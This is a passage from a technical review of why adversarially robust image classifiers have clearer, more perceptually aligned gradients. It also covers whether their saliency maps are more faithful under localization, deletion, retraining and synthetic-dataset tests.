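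Their experiments suggest that the prediction holds more widely. In one, they trained networks on points in a square whose central part had random labels, so the data did not determine where the boundary between the classes should run. Standard training produced a very wavy boundary there. Adversarial training with L∞ attacks produced a short, simple boundary that ran mostly parallel to the axes, so the gradient depended on one coordinate at a time. With L2 attacks, the boundary was also short and simple but ran diagonally.

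They also trained two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden units to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. They measured how sparse the gradients were with Hoyer sparsity, which is 0 when all gradient values are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero. It was about 0.12 with standard training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 with adversarial training, and 0.22 with the objective from the theorem. These results, and the finding that L2 training did not make a deeper network's gradients sparser, are good evidence that the L1 penalty causes the sparsity.

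But the theorem does not determine which pixels keep their gradient, and a sparse map could be a few scattered dots. The skin-lesion classifiers also had readable maps without an L1 penalty, so something else must explain why the gradient follows the object.

### Distance to the boundary and resemblance to the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, started from the resemblance between the map and the image. They defined alignment as

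$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|}$$

where Ψ is the class score and the angle brackets stand for multiplying two lists of values pixel by pixel and adding up the results. For a given image, alignment is highest when the gradient is proportional to the image or to its negative. Multiplying the gradient by a constant changes nothing.

A linear classifier with score ⟨x, z⟩ changes its decision when the score crosses zero. The shortest path to that boundary is along z, where a step of length t changes the score by t‖z‖, so the distance to the boundary is |⟨x, z⟩|/‖z‖. This distance equals the alignment, because the gradient of the score is z. It is also the size of the smallest successful L2 attack, so among these linear classifiers, a more robust one must have a map that looks more like the image. In the example above, both classifiers have an alignment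 of 1, and the one whose weights copy the picture has 1.41.

Adding a constant b to the score already breaks the equality. The distance becomes |⟨x, z⟩ + b|/‖z‖, so a large constant can keep an image far from the boundary even if the map looks nothing like it. A ReLU network can be highly nonlinear and still keep the equality, provided that it has no such constants (biases) and the calculation treats the scores as straight lines around the image. With biases, Etmann and colleagues derived a bound:

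$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \alpha^\dagger(x) + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}$$

The left side is the distance to the boundary under this straight-line approximation. On the right, g† is the gradient of the predicted class's score minus its nearest rival's, α† is that gradient's alignment with the image, and β† is the part of the score difference that comes from the biases. A robust network must have an aligned gradient if the last term is small, but can be robust without one if the term is large. Saliency maps usually show the gradient of one class score instead of a difference, which further weakens the connection.

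To test the connection, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned ResNet-50s on ImageNet, using a gradient penalty of varying strength instead of adversarial training. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, although it levelled off on MNIST. Within a single MNIST model, an image's alignment was strongly correlated with how hard the image was to attack, but within an ImageNet model there was no visible correlation.

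The bound helps to explain this difference. In the least robust ImageNet model, the part of the score difference that depends directly on the image was about 40% as large as the whole difference, so the biases mattered a lot. In the most robust model, it was nearly 100%. Robust training therefore seems to have made these networks behave more like the linear case, strengthening both their robustness and its connection to alignment. On MNIST, the networks started out nearly linear, but the direct part fell below 50% in the most robust ones, at about the point where alignment levelled off.

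Alignment is an imperfect measure of what a viewer sees. It depends on how the image values are scaled and shifted, and black pixels, which have value zero, add nothing to the product even if the map highlights them. On ImageNet, the product of image and gradient was also centred near zero, so the gradient resembled the negative of the image about as often as the image itself. The rising median showed only that the products were more spread out. The linear argument plausibly explains some resemblance, but it can't explain the detail of a deep network's map.

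### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the explanation in the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With the two classes labelled y = +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has done the worst:

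$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Features that meet the first condition but not the second are useful but non-robust. Standard training uses them because they help predict the label. If they are too faint for people to notice, a standard model's gradient may look like noise and still correctly show what the model responds to. Adversarial training makes these features unreliable, so the network has to use the features that remain reliable, which are more often visible to people.

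To show that invisible features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looked wrong to a person, such as a dog labeled "cat". They gave each image a random target class, altered it slightly until a standard model put it in that class, and used the target as its new label. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. It reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on the reduced, nine-class ImageNet.

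In a harder version, all the images in each class were given the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible objects would do badly on the test. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. The faint changes to the images must have carried information that also helps classify real photographs.

They also did the reverse, using representation inversion on a robust model to build a training set that kept mainly the features this model used. Standard training on those images, without attacks, produced a classifier with considerable robustness.

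A simple mathematical model shows how this could affect the gradient. Let the images in each class follow a normal distribution, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best classifier has a gradient proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, so it gives a large weight to any feature with little variance, however small the difference between the classes. L2 adversarial training learns the same means but replaces Σ with

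$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where λ falls as the attack budget grows. The added multiple of the identity matrix I makes the classifier act as if every feature were noisier, which matters most for the features with the least noise.

Suppose one feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, while another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The standard weights are 1 and 10, so the gradient points almost entirely along the second feature, at an angle of 79° to the line between the class means. With λ = 10, the robust weights are about 0.84 and 0.73, and the angle falls to 35°. Following the gradient now makes an image of one class more like the other. Ilyas and colleagues proved a worst-case version of this result.

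The relabelling experiments are strong evidence that standard models use invisible but predictive patterns, but a simple dataset suggests that some of the static in a gradient doesn't come from such patterns. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) put a handwritten digit in a randomly chosen half of each image and a fixed pattern in the other half. Only the digit determined the class. The gradients of standard models highlighted both halves, while those of L2-trained robust models highlighted only the digit.

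Shah and colleagues attribute the false highlights to leakage from other images, where the digit is in the highlighted half. The strokes of a digit are large and easy to see, so invisible features don't explain this mistake or how robust training corrects it.

### Sensitivity in directions that real images never take

Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static. Real photographs lie on a thin, curved surface within the space of all arrangements, and researchers call this surface the data manifold. Turning a dog's head changes a photograph in a way that keeps it on the surface, while adding noise moves the photograph off it. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* proposes that robust models have clear gradients because they are less sensitive to changes off the manifold than to changes along it.

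For very small random noise u, with u_off the part that leaves the manifold, the paper proves that two ratios are the same:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x+u)-f(x))^2} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

The left side compares the effect of noise off the manifold with the effect of all the noise. The right side is the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold. Both sides measure the same thing because tiny noise changes the output by the gradient multiplied by the noise. To explain the gradients, we therefore need to explain why robust training would remove sensitivity off the manifold when the attack treats all directions alike.

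The proposed explanation is that a classifier must respond to some changes along the manifold to tell dogs from cats, so a gradient penalty that reduces this sensitivity too far raises the classification loss. Classifying the training images doesn't require sensitivity off the manifold, so the penalty can remove it without raising the loss. If so, experiments should show that as training becomes more robust, sensitivity off the manifold falls first, and accuracy drops only when sensitivity along the manifold starts to fall too.

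ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 behaved this way in an experiment that estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. Standard models were more sensitive to random changes off the manifold than along it. As robust training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point both fell, and accuracy fell steeply. The gradients were clearest at intermediate strengths of robust training, which explains why training against too strong an attack can spoil a saliency map.

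On this account, if the background of an image carries no information about the label, the best possible classifier ignores it, and its gradient there is zero. In a version of MNIST with an added letter "A" unrelated to the label, a standard ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust ResNet-18. The account also fits Shah and colleagues' images, where the fixed pattern is uninformative.

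This explanation has two difficulties. In a varied dataset with many classes, the background often helps predict the label, so even a perfect classifier's map would not highlight only the object. The paper also does not rigorously prove that robust training of a deep network removes sensitivity off the manifold first.

The autoencoder also makes it hard to decide between this account and that of Ilyas and colleagues. The faint patterns they describe help to classify real photographs, so they belong to the manifold, and losing them should reduce accuracy. But an autoencoder that compresses images probably discards very faint patterns, and the experiment would then count them as off the manifold. Both accounts may be partly right, because robust training could first remove sensitivity to useless static and then, at larger budgets, to faint patterns that were useful. That would fit the results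 for the ImageNet networks trained at nine L2 budgets, which lost almost no accuracy at the smallest budget and far more at larger ones.

The manifold account also does not fit neatly with the sparsity theorem. Lunk and colleagues assume that the data have some density everywhere in the region, while the manifold account requires nearly all of it to be empty.

### A model of the images inside the classifier

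Srinivas and Fleuret raise a more basic doubt about what a gradient shows. A classifier computes a score fᵢ(x) for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same function g(x) to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it cancels in the softmax, but it adds ∇g to the gradient of every score. In principle, someone could choose g so that every saliency map of these gradients showed the same unrelated image, without altering any predictions. Adversarial training can't rule this out, since the loss on an attacked image doesn't depend on g either. Gradients of the loss, like the ones Tsipras and colleagues plotted, are therefore unaffected by g.

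Srinivas and Fleuret offer an explanation for why score gradients usually show something sensible. They observe that the scores can also serve as a model of the images, which they call the implicit density model. If exp(fᵢ(x)) is proportional to the probability of finding image x in class i, the gradient of fᵢ points towards images more typical of the class. They suggest that gradients look meaningful when the implicit density model matches the real distribution of images.

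They tested the idea by training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 to make the match better or worse. To improve it, they used score matching, which trains the gradient of the scores to agree with the gradient of the true log-density. They then used each network's gradients to turn noise into pictures of each class and had a separately trained classifier identify them.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated pictures identified correctly |
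|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Made to match worse | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The networks with better pictures also had more perceptually aligned gradients, and the network trained to match worse had the noisiest gradients. Because the experiment both improved and worsened the match, it is better evidence than a correlation would be. However, the gradient penalty did better than score matching even though it does not explicitly aim to model images, and Srinivas and Fleuret could not explain why. They did not test adversarially trained networks, and only conjecture that adversarial training has a similar effect.

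They also deleted the pixels that a map ranked lowest and recorded how well the standard network still classified the images. The gradients of the score-matched and penalized networks identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use these maps as explanations, because the maps may describe the images more than the network's decision.

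*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* used the gradient of the log-density as a stand-in for the gradient of a perfect classifier, so its comparison with image probabilities fits both the density account and the manifold account. The two accounts differ most over uninformative backgrounds, which a density model has to represent but a perfect classifier can ignore. The experiment with the letter "A" does not show which account is right, because it measured class probabilities, in which anything common to all the scores cancels out. Measuring the raw scores on the same images might show which is right.

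### Robustness without adversarial training

If clear gradients come from robustness itself, other ways of making a network robust should produce them too. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) tested this with randomized smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many copies of the image with random noise added. Unlike adversarial training, smoothing guarantees that no L2 attack below a certain size can change the prediction.

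They trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs and then changed images step by step to raise the smoothed score of a chosen class. The changes could reach an L2 size of 40, which is about 26 brightness levels out of 255 if spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image. This procedure only made the image look noisy with a standard network, but with the smoothed network it produced recognizable features of the chosen class, as it did with an adversarially trained one. Smoothing with more noise tended to produce a single coherent object, while less noise produced scattered parts.

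The evidence is a set of pictures that readers must judge by eye. Each step also averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies, much as SmoothGrad does, so some of the effect may come from the averaging rather than from what the network learned. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* gives firmer support with measurements on CIFAR-10. Similarity to the log-density gradient showed the same rise and fall under several kinds of robust training, including a plain gradient penalty, so adversarial examples are not necessary for clear gradients.

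### From aligned gradients to robustness

The link may also run the other way. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have aligned gradients without showing them a single attacked image. Alongside the usual loss, they penalized the angle between the gradient of each class score and a target direction for that class:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y) + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{C}\big(1-\cos(\nabla_x f_t(x),\, g(x,t))\big)$$

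Choosing the target g(x, t) is difficult because nobody knows what the correct gradient looks like. The simplest targets point from the image towards a representative of class t, such as the average of its training images. The most elaborate targets come from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Subtracting its estimate for images in general from its estimate for class t gives the direction in which class t becomes more probable.

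Ganz and colleagues then attacked the classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | L2 attack, budget 0.5 | L∞ attack, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
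| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Aligning the gradients made the network far more robust than standard training did, but adversarial training gave higher accuracy on clean images and against the attack used in training. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion-based method reached 65.96% accuracy under L2 attack, compared with 46.04% for L2 adversarial training. However, the diffusion model acted as an extra teacher, which the adversarially trained networks did not have.

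This result looks puzzling because the penalty ignores the gradient's length, and only the length matters in the dual-norm formula. Etmann and colleagues' linear case suggests an explanation. Rescaling the whole gradient does not change the distance to the boundary, so that distance depends on the gradient's direction. When the gradient points towards the other class instead of along some faint pattern, an attacker has to change the image more to cross the boundary.

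It is less clear whether the gradients' direction has to make sense to people. On CIFAR-10, gradients that pointed towards class averages raised accuracy under L2 attack from zero to 47%, even though the average of all the cats, for example, is a blur. A smooth target may be enough for a convolutional network. The quality of the target mattered a great deal on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Class averages gave only 13.73% accuracy there under the same attack, while diffusion-based targets gave 61.02%.

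Ganz and colleagues also added the alignment penalty to L2 adversarial training. Accuracy under L2 attack rose only from 60.82% to 61.73%, but accuracy under L∞ attack, which the network had not been trained against, rose from 19.63% to 23.52%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.25 points.

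## Are the clearer maps more faithful to the model?

A saliency map can look sharp without being faithful. Guided backpropagation, an older method that sets negative values to zero as it traces the gradient back through the network, draws crisp outlines of the object. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) point out that the method mostly recovers parts of the input image and has little to do with the network's decision. They therefore warn against judging robust models by how their gradients look.

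Researchers can only test a map's faithfulness indirectly, because they have no way to look up which pixels a deep network used. Every test relies on an assumption that may fail more for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones, or the reverse.

### The tests and their assumptions

Localization tests compare the map with a box that a person drew around the object. In the Pointing Game, a map passes if its single highest pixel lies inside the box. Weakly supervised localization is stricter. It fits a second box to the highlighted region, and the map passes if the intersection of the two boxes, divided by their union, exceeds 0.5.

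Both tests assume that the network uses the object. If a classifier recognizes pandas by the bamboo behind them, a faithful map highlights the bamboo and fails, while a misleading map that highlights the panda passes. Even a simple bell-shaped blob, drawn without any network, passes the stricter test about 52% of the time on ImageNet, because many of the objects are large.

Deletion and Insertion test a map against the network itself. Deletion replaces pixels with grey, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the probability of the class after each step. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from a grey image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. Both tests treat each pixel as a separate piece of evidence and assume that a grey pixel is equivalent to a missing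 one. But a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, and the probability may fall because of the holes rather than the loss of the pixels they replaced.

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) accounts for the holes left by deleted pixels by training a new network on images that all have them. If the new network still classifies well without the highest-ranked pixels, those pixels can't have mattered much. This test assumes that the new network learns the same features as the original one, whose map is being tested.

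### Twelve ImageNet networks

*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) applied the first four tests to 12 networks. Five were standard models with different architectures, and five were robust versions of the same architectures, trained against an L2 attack with a budget of 3. The last two were ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, a method that mixes clean and attacked images.

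The study used nine attribution methods. Three rely on input gradients: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which estimates what each pixel contributes across many combinations of present and absent pixels. Two, CAM and Grad-CAM, use class activation maps. The other four are perturbation-based: RISE, LIME, Meaningful Perturbation and Extremal Perturbation.

Each evaluation used 2,000 images. In the main experiments, both networks in each pair, standard and robust, classified every image correctly. Nourelahi and colleagues left out photographs with more than one bounding box or with a box covering more than half the image, since almost any map does well on a very large object.

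These are the percentages of maps that passed for the two ResNet-50s:

| Attribution method | Pointing Game, standard | Pointing Game, robust | Stricter test, standard | Stricter test, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 64.50 | 86.15 | 36.45 | 54.05 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.30 | 86.65 | 40.55 | 51.35 |
| SHAP | 74.05 | 87.35 | 36.25 | 52.15 |
| CAM | 92.00 | 91.95 | 65.80 | 67.10 |
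| Grad-CAM | 91.95 | 91.95 | 66.10 | 67.15 |
| RISE | 93.20 | 92.05 | 52.60 | 65.75 |
| LIME | 81.05 | 78.80 | 45.50 | 46.95 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 72.70 | 63.95 | 33.45 | 30.85 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 91.25 | 90.15 | 58.00 | 57.90 |

The gradient-based maps improved greatly, and across all five architectures the improvement was statistically significant on both tests. The differences for the CAM-based and perturbation-based groups were not significant. But some gradient-based methods did worse on AlexNet, where the pass rate on the stricter test fell from 43.90% to 36.70% for Integrated Gradients and from 39.95% to 32.85% for SHAP.

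Grouping the methods also hides RISE's results on the stricter test, where it did better on the robust network in all five pairs, by 4 to 18 points. Meaningful and Extremal Perturbation did worse on the robust network in all five. RISE's gain may come partly from its settings, which Nourelahi and colleagues tuned separately for each network. The best mask size was different for every robust model.

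The table gives little reason to train a robust model just to locate an object. Grad-CAM on the standard ResNet-50 beats the plain gradient on the robust one by about 6 points in the Pointing Game and 12 in the stricter test, and the standard model also classifies more accurately. Grad-CAM takes 34 milliseconds per image, compared with about 8.5 seconds for RISE. But its map is coarse, and the fine detail of a gradient may matter in tasks such as examining a skin lesion.

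On 2,000 randomly chosen images, including ones the networks misclassified, robust models still did better with gradient-based maps, but standard models now did better with perturbation-based methods. RISE passed the Pointing Game on 89.60% of images for the standard ResNet-50 and 82.05% for the robust one. The robust network misclassifies more of these images, which may be why masking parts of the object has a less consistent effect on its output.

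### Confidence distorts Deletion and Insertion

With all three groups of methods, the robust models scored better than the standard ones on Deletion but worse on Insertion. Taken at face value, these scores would make the robust models' maps more faithful by one measure and less faithful by the other.

Nourelahi and colleagues attribute this contradiction to the networks' confidence. On images that both classified correctly, the standard ResNet-50 gave its predicted class an average probability of 0.89, and the robust one gave 0.56. Suppose the two maps rank pixels equally well, and that in both networks the probability falls in a straight line to zero as pixels are removed. The area under the line is half its starting height, which is 0.445 for the standard network and 0.28 for the robust one. A smaller area is better on Deletion, so the robust network wins only because its line starts lower.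 On Insertion, the lines rise from zero to the same heights and the areas are the same, but a larger area is better, so the standard network wins.

Across networks, average confidence and average Deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. In one example, CAM produced nearly identical maps of a pay phone for the standard and robust GoogLeNets, yet the robust map scored better on Deletion and the standard map scored better on Insertion. Over all the maps, Deletion and Insertion scores had a rank correlation of 0.86. Because lower is better for Deletion and higher is better for Insertion, maps that did well on Insertion usually did badly on Deletion.

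A rough correction is to divide each area by the network's average confidence. Applied to the published scores of the two ResNet-50s, it gives these figures, with the standard model first in each cell:

| Attribution method | Deletion | Deletion ÷ confidence | Insertion | Insertion ÷ confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.125 / 0.078 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.585 / 0.500 | 0.66 / 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.086 / 0.045 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.630 / 0.530 | 0.71 / 0.95 |
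| Grad-CAM | 0.115 / 0.056 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.800 / 0.466 | 0.90 / 0.83 |
| RISE | 0.108 / 0.050 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.819 / 0.469 | 0.92 / 0.84 |

The plain gradient's advantage on Deletion disappears, and the other three advantages shrink. On Insertion, the two gradient-based methods now do better on the robust network, while Grad-CAM and RISE still do better on the standard one. This agrees fairly well with the localization results, in which mainly the gradient-based maps improved. The correction doesn't establish that these maps are more faithful, though, because the test restores scattered pixels when it uses a gradient-based map, and a robust network may handle scattered pixels on grey better whether or not those pixels are important.

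The AdvProp networks allow a cleaner comparison because they are about as confident as the standard ResNet-50. One of them, trained against a single-step attack, had an average confidence of 0.91 and a clean accuracy of 77.31%, slightly above the standard network's 76.15%. With the plain gradient, its Insertion score was 0.699, compared with 0.585 for the standard network, and its Deletion score was nearly the same (0.120, compared with 0.125). Its plain gradient passed the Pointing Game on 75.60% of images, about halfway between the standard and the robust model. So part of the improvement in gradient maps seems to be real, and it doesn't always come with lower accuracy.

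Apart from the problem with confidence, the two tests can disagree about which attribution method is best. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) ran both on a single standard ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, recording accuracy instead of probability. Of six attribution methods, Integrated Gradients came first on Deletion and last on Insertion, while Grad-CAM did the reverse. Differences in confidence between networks can't explain this, because they tested only one network.

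The arrangement of the pixels probably affects the scores. Removing scattered pixels roughens the texture everywhere and leaves no part of the object intact, so the network's predictions worsen quickly. Restoring scattered pixels gives the network little it can recognize, while restoring a solid patch gives it a piece of the object. If this is right, scattered maps score better on Deletion and compact maps score better on Insertion, even when neither kind identifies the important pixels any better. Adversarial training changes how compact the gradients are, so raw scores on either test are weak evidence about faithfulness.

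### Retraining on the highlighted pixels

Nourelahi and colleagues skipped remove-and-retrain because of the computation it requires, and they acknowledge that it might change some of their conclusions. Kim and colleagues had already tried it on CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network that reached 73.6% accuracy under standard training. They trained versions of the network against L2 and L∞ attacks of increasing strength and ranked the pixels by the gradient of the loss, with and without multiplying it by the image.

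For each ranking, they blanked out between 10% and 90% of the pixels, trained three new networks on the result and averaged their accuracy. They did this once removing the highest-ranked pixels first and once removing the lowest-ranked first. The score was the improvement over a random ranking. It rose with the strength of the training attack in every combination except the plain gradient of L2-trained networks when they removed the lowest-ranked pixels.

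Clean accuracy fell almost as steadily as these scores rose. For the same loss in accuracy, maps from L2-trained networks were slightly better at identifying important pixels, and maps from L∞-trained networks were much better at identifying unimportant ones. This fits how the maps looked, since the L∞ gradients were sparse and broken up while the L2 gradients were smoother and covered more of the image.

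Shah and colleagues made the test stricter with DiffROAR. They keep only the top k per cent of pixels in every image, set the rest to zero, and train a new network of the same architecture. They then do the same with the bottom k per cent and subtract:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k\%) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with small gradients predict the class better than the pixels with large ones, so the ranking is worse than random.

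This happened with standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever less than about 40% of the pixels were kept. On Fashion-MNIST, the gradients of a standard fully connected network did no better than random. A standard network scored above zero throughout only on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The robust models scored above zero on all four datasets, and stronger training attacks gave higher scores. On SVHN, the robust models beat the standard network by roughly 10 to 30 points when 10% of the pixels were kept.

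The result held for other architectures too. When Shah and colleagues kept 20% of the pixels, standard versions of DenseNet-121, InceptionV3 and VGG-11 scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, while versions trained against an L∞ attack of 6 brightness levels scored about 15. Changing the learning rate of the retrained networks or replacing the missing pixels with noise instead of zeros made no real difference. Without retraining, however, standard fully connected networks also passed the test, so the contrast with robust models was no longer consistent.

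This is the best evidence on real photographs that robust gradients rank pixels better. But DiffROAR measures how well a new network can predict the label from the highlighted pixels, which depends partly on the dataset. The new network need not be robust, so it may use faint patterns that the robust model ignores. If gradients partly describe what images of a class look like, as Srinivas and Fleuret suspect, a map could score well by marking the object even where the classifier relied on something else.

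The shape of the gaps can also affect the score. If a map follows the outline of a dog, blanking out its highest-ranked pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognize. A good map could therefore score worse than it should. On the ROAD test, which fills in the gaps, robust models scored clearly higher in only some of the comparisons by Bhusal and colleagues.

### A dataset with a known answer

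To avoid relying on retrained networks, Shah and colleagues used BlockMNIST, their dataset of images that each pair a digit with an uninformative pattern. Both standard and robust models classify it with 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changes the predicted class. A good map should therefore highlight only the digit, which the robust models' gradients did and the standard models' gradients did not.

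To test their explanation that features leak from other images, they made a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, where the digit is always in the top half. Standard networks trained on this dataset produced maps that highlighted only the digit. When the digit was moved to the bottom half, the networks' accuracy dropped to about 55%, close to chance for two classes. They had learned to detect digits only in the top half, so they had no digit features for the bottom half that could leak into the maps.

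A small example shows how adversarial training can stop the leak. Suppose an image consists of five numbers, four of them 0 and the fifth either 1 or −1, and the sign of the fifth gives the class. A network that adds up the numbers classifies every image correctly, but its gradient is 1 at all five positions, so its map also highlights the four empty positions. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.35 can lower every number by 0.35, which takes the sum from 1 to −0.75 and reverses the decision.

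Another network might ignore the first 0.35 of each number, whatever its sign, and add up what is left. The same image then scores 0.65, and the attack only lowers this to 0.30, because the changes to the four empty positions are too small to count. The gradient is 1 at the position that holds the signal and 0 everywhere else. The map is correct because this network does not respond to small changes in places with no signal.

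Shah and colleagues ran this experiment with wide networks and five further positions that were always empty. The standard network gave equal weight to all five positions where a signal could appear, while the network adversarially trained with an L∞ budget of 0.35 highlighted only the position that held the signal. They also proved part of this result for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. At least one of the classifiers with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large at every position where a signal can appear and zero at the positions that are always empty.

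Whether the standard network's map is wrong depends on what the map is for. Adding faint digit strokes to the pattern would change the network's score, and the gradient correctly reflects this. But the same map is misleading as a list of what mattered in this particular image, because a viewer would naturally conclude that the network was using the pattern. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity to such hypothetical changes is natural, but object to presenting it as an explanation of the image at hand.

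Other methods share this fault with gradients. Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all highlighted the pattern on standard networks but only the digit on robust ones. Because occlusion covers one small patch at a time and records the change in output, its result raises doubt about whether the standard networks ignored the pattern. Shah and colleagues checked that removing the pattern left the predicted class unchanged, but the score for that class may still have changed. If it did, a standard network was using the pattern slightly, and some of the highlighting was correct.

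### Adding the map to the image

Nielsen and colleagues wanted a test that neither removes pixels nor retrains the network, since removal creates unfamiliar images and retraining replaces the model under examination. Their method, EvalAttAI, adds a faint copy of the map to the image, several times over:

$$x_{s+1} = x_s + \varepsilon a$$

Here a is the saliency map and ε is 0.1. If the map marks the pixels that affect the network's predictions, accuracy should fall faster than it does with added random noise.

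The experiments used CIFAR-10 and three sets of small medical images of colon tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. They compared a standard ResNet-18 with one trained on noisy images and with a Bayesian network, which keeps a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. No network had consistently more faithful maps across the methods and datasets. Only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad reliably did better than random noise. With the plain gradient, the Bayesian network scored best.

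Nielsen and colleagues conclude that robust networks in general may not be more explainable, even though their maps look more plausible. But neither of their robust networks was adversarially trained, so the result isn't direct evidence against the findings of Shah and colleagues. Training with noise barely changed accuracy on the medical images, and it may not have changed the networks much either.

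EvalAttAI would also be a poor way to compare standard and adversarially trained models. Adding a gradient to an image is close to what an attacker does, which gives the plain gradient an advantage over every other map. Adversarial training trains a network to stay accurate under this kind of change, so a robust network could have a perfectly faithful gradient and still score badly. Comparing the drop in accuracy with the effect of random noise doesn't remove the problem.

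### Gradients and the decision boundary

All these tests measure which pixels matter to the output. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) argues that an explanation of a classification should instead describe the boundary between the classes. For a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular, or normal, to that boundary, hence the title.

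A ReLU network is linear only within separate regions of its input space. The gradient is constant within each region and perpendicular to the decision boundary the network would have if that region's linear function applied everywhere. The real boundary may lie in another region and have a different orientation, in which case the gradient at the image doesn't show that orientation. This is also why an attack with many small steps usually works better than an attack with one big step.

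Wang and colleagues show that the error is small if the gradient changes slowly. Let g(x) be the gradient at the image, x′ the nearest point on the boundary, and n the boundary's normal vector there. If the gradient changes by at most λ for each unit of distance from x, then

$$\lVert n - g(x) \rVert \le \lambda \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

They infer that robust models' gradients, which tend to be steadier, come closer to the true normal. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this, because adversarial training also pushes the boundary away from the image, which increases the right-hand side. If the boundary ends up ten times as far away, the gradient has to become more than ten times as steady before the bound improves.

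Measurements support the idea that adversarial training brings the gradient at an image closer to the gradient at the nearby decision boundary. On 1,500 photographs from ImageNette, the average distance between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the nearest boundary point found was 8.48 for a standard ResNet-50, 0.41 for a version trained with an L2 budget of 3, and 1.61 for one trained with an L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels. Some of this drop may only reflect the smaller gradients of robust models, since halving two gradients also halves the distance between them. The angle between the gradients would be a better test because it doesn't depend on their size.

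If closeness to the boundary normal makes a map good, measuring at the boundary should improve the maps of standard models. Wang and colleagues proposed two ways to do this. The boundary-based saliency map is the gradient at the nearest adversarial example, which they find by running several attacks and keeping the closest successful result. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from that example to the image, whereas ordinary Integrated Gradients starts from a black image.

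Starting at the boundary, from the nearest adversarial example, avoids the colour bias that a black baseline introduces. With a black baseline, ordinary Integrated Gradients gives the black parts of a dog almost no attribution, however much the network relies on them, because they hardly differ from the baseline.

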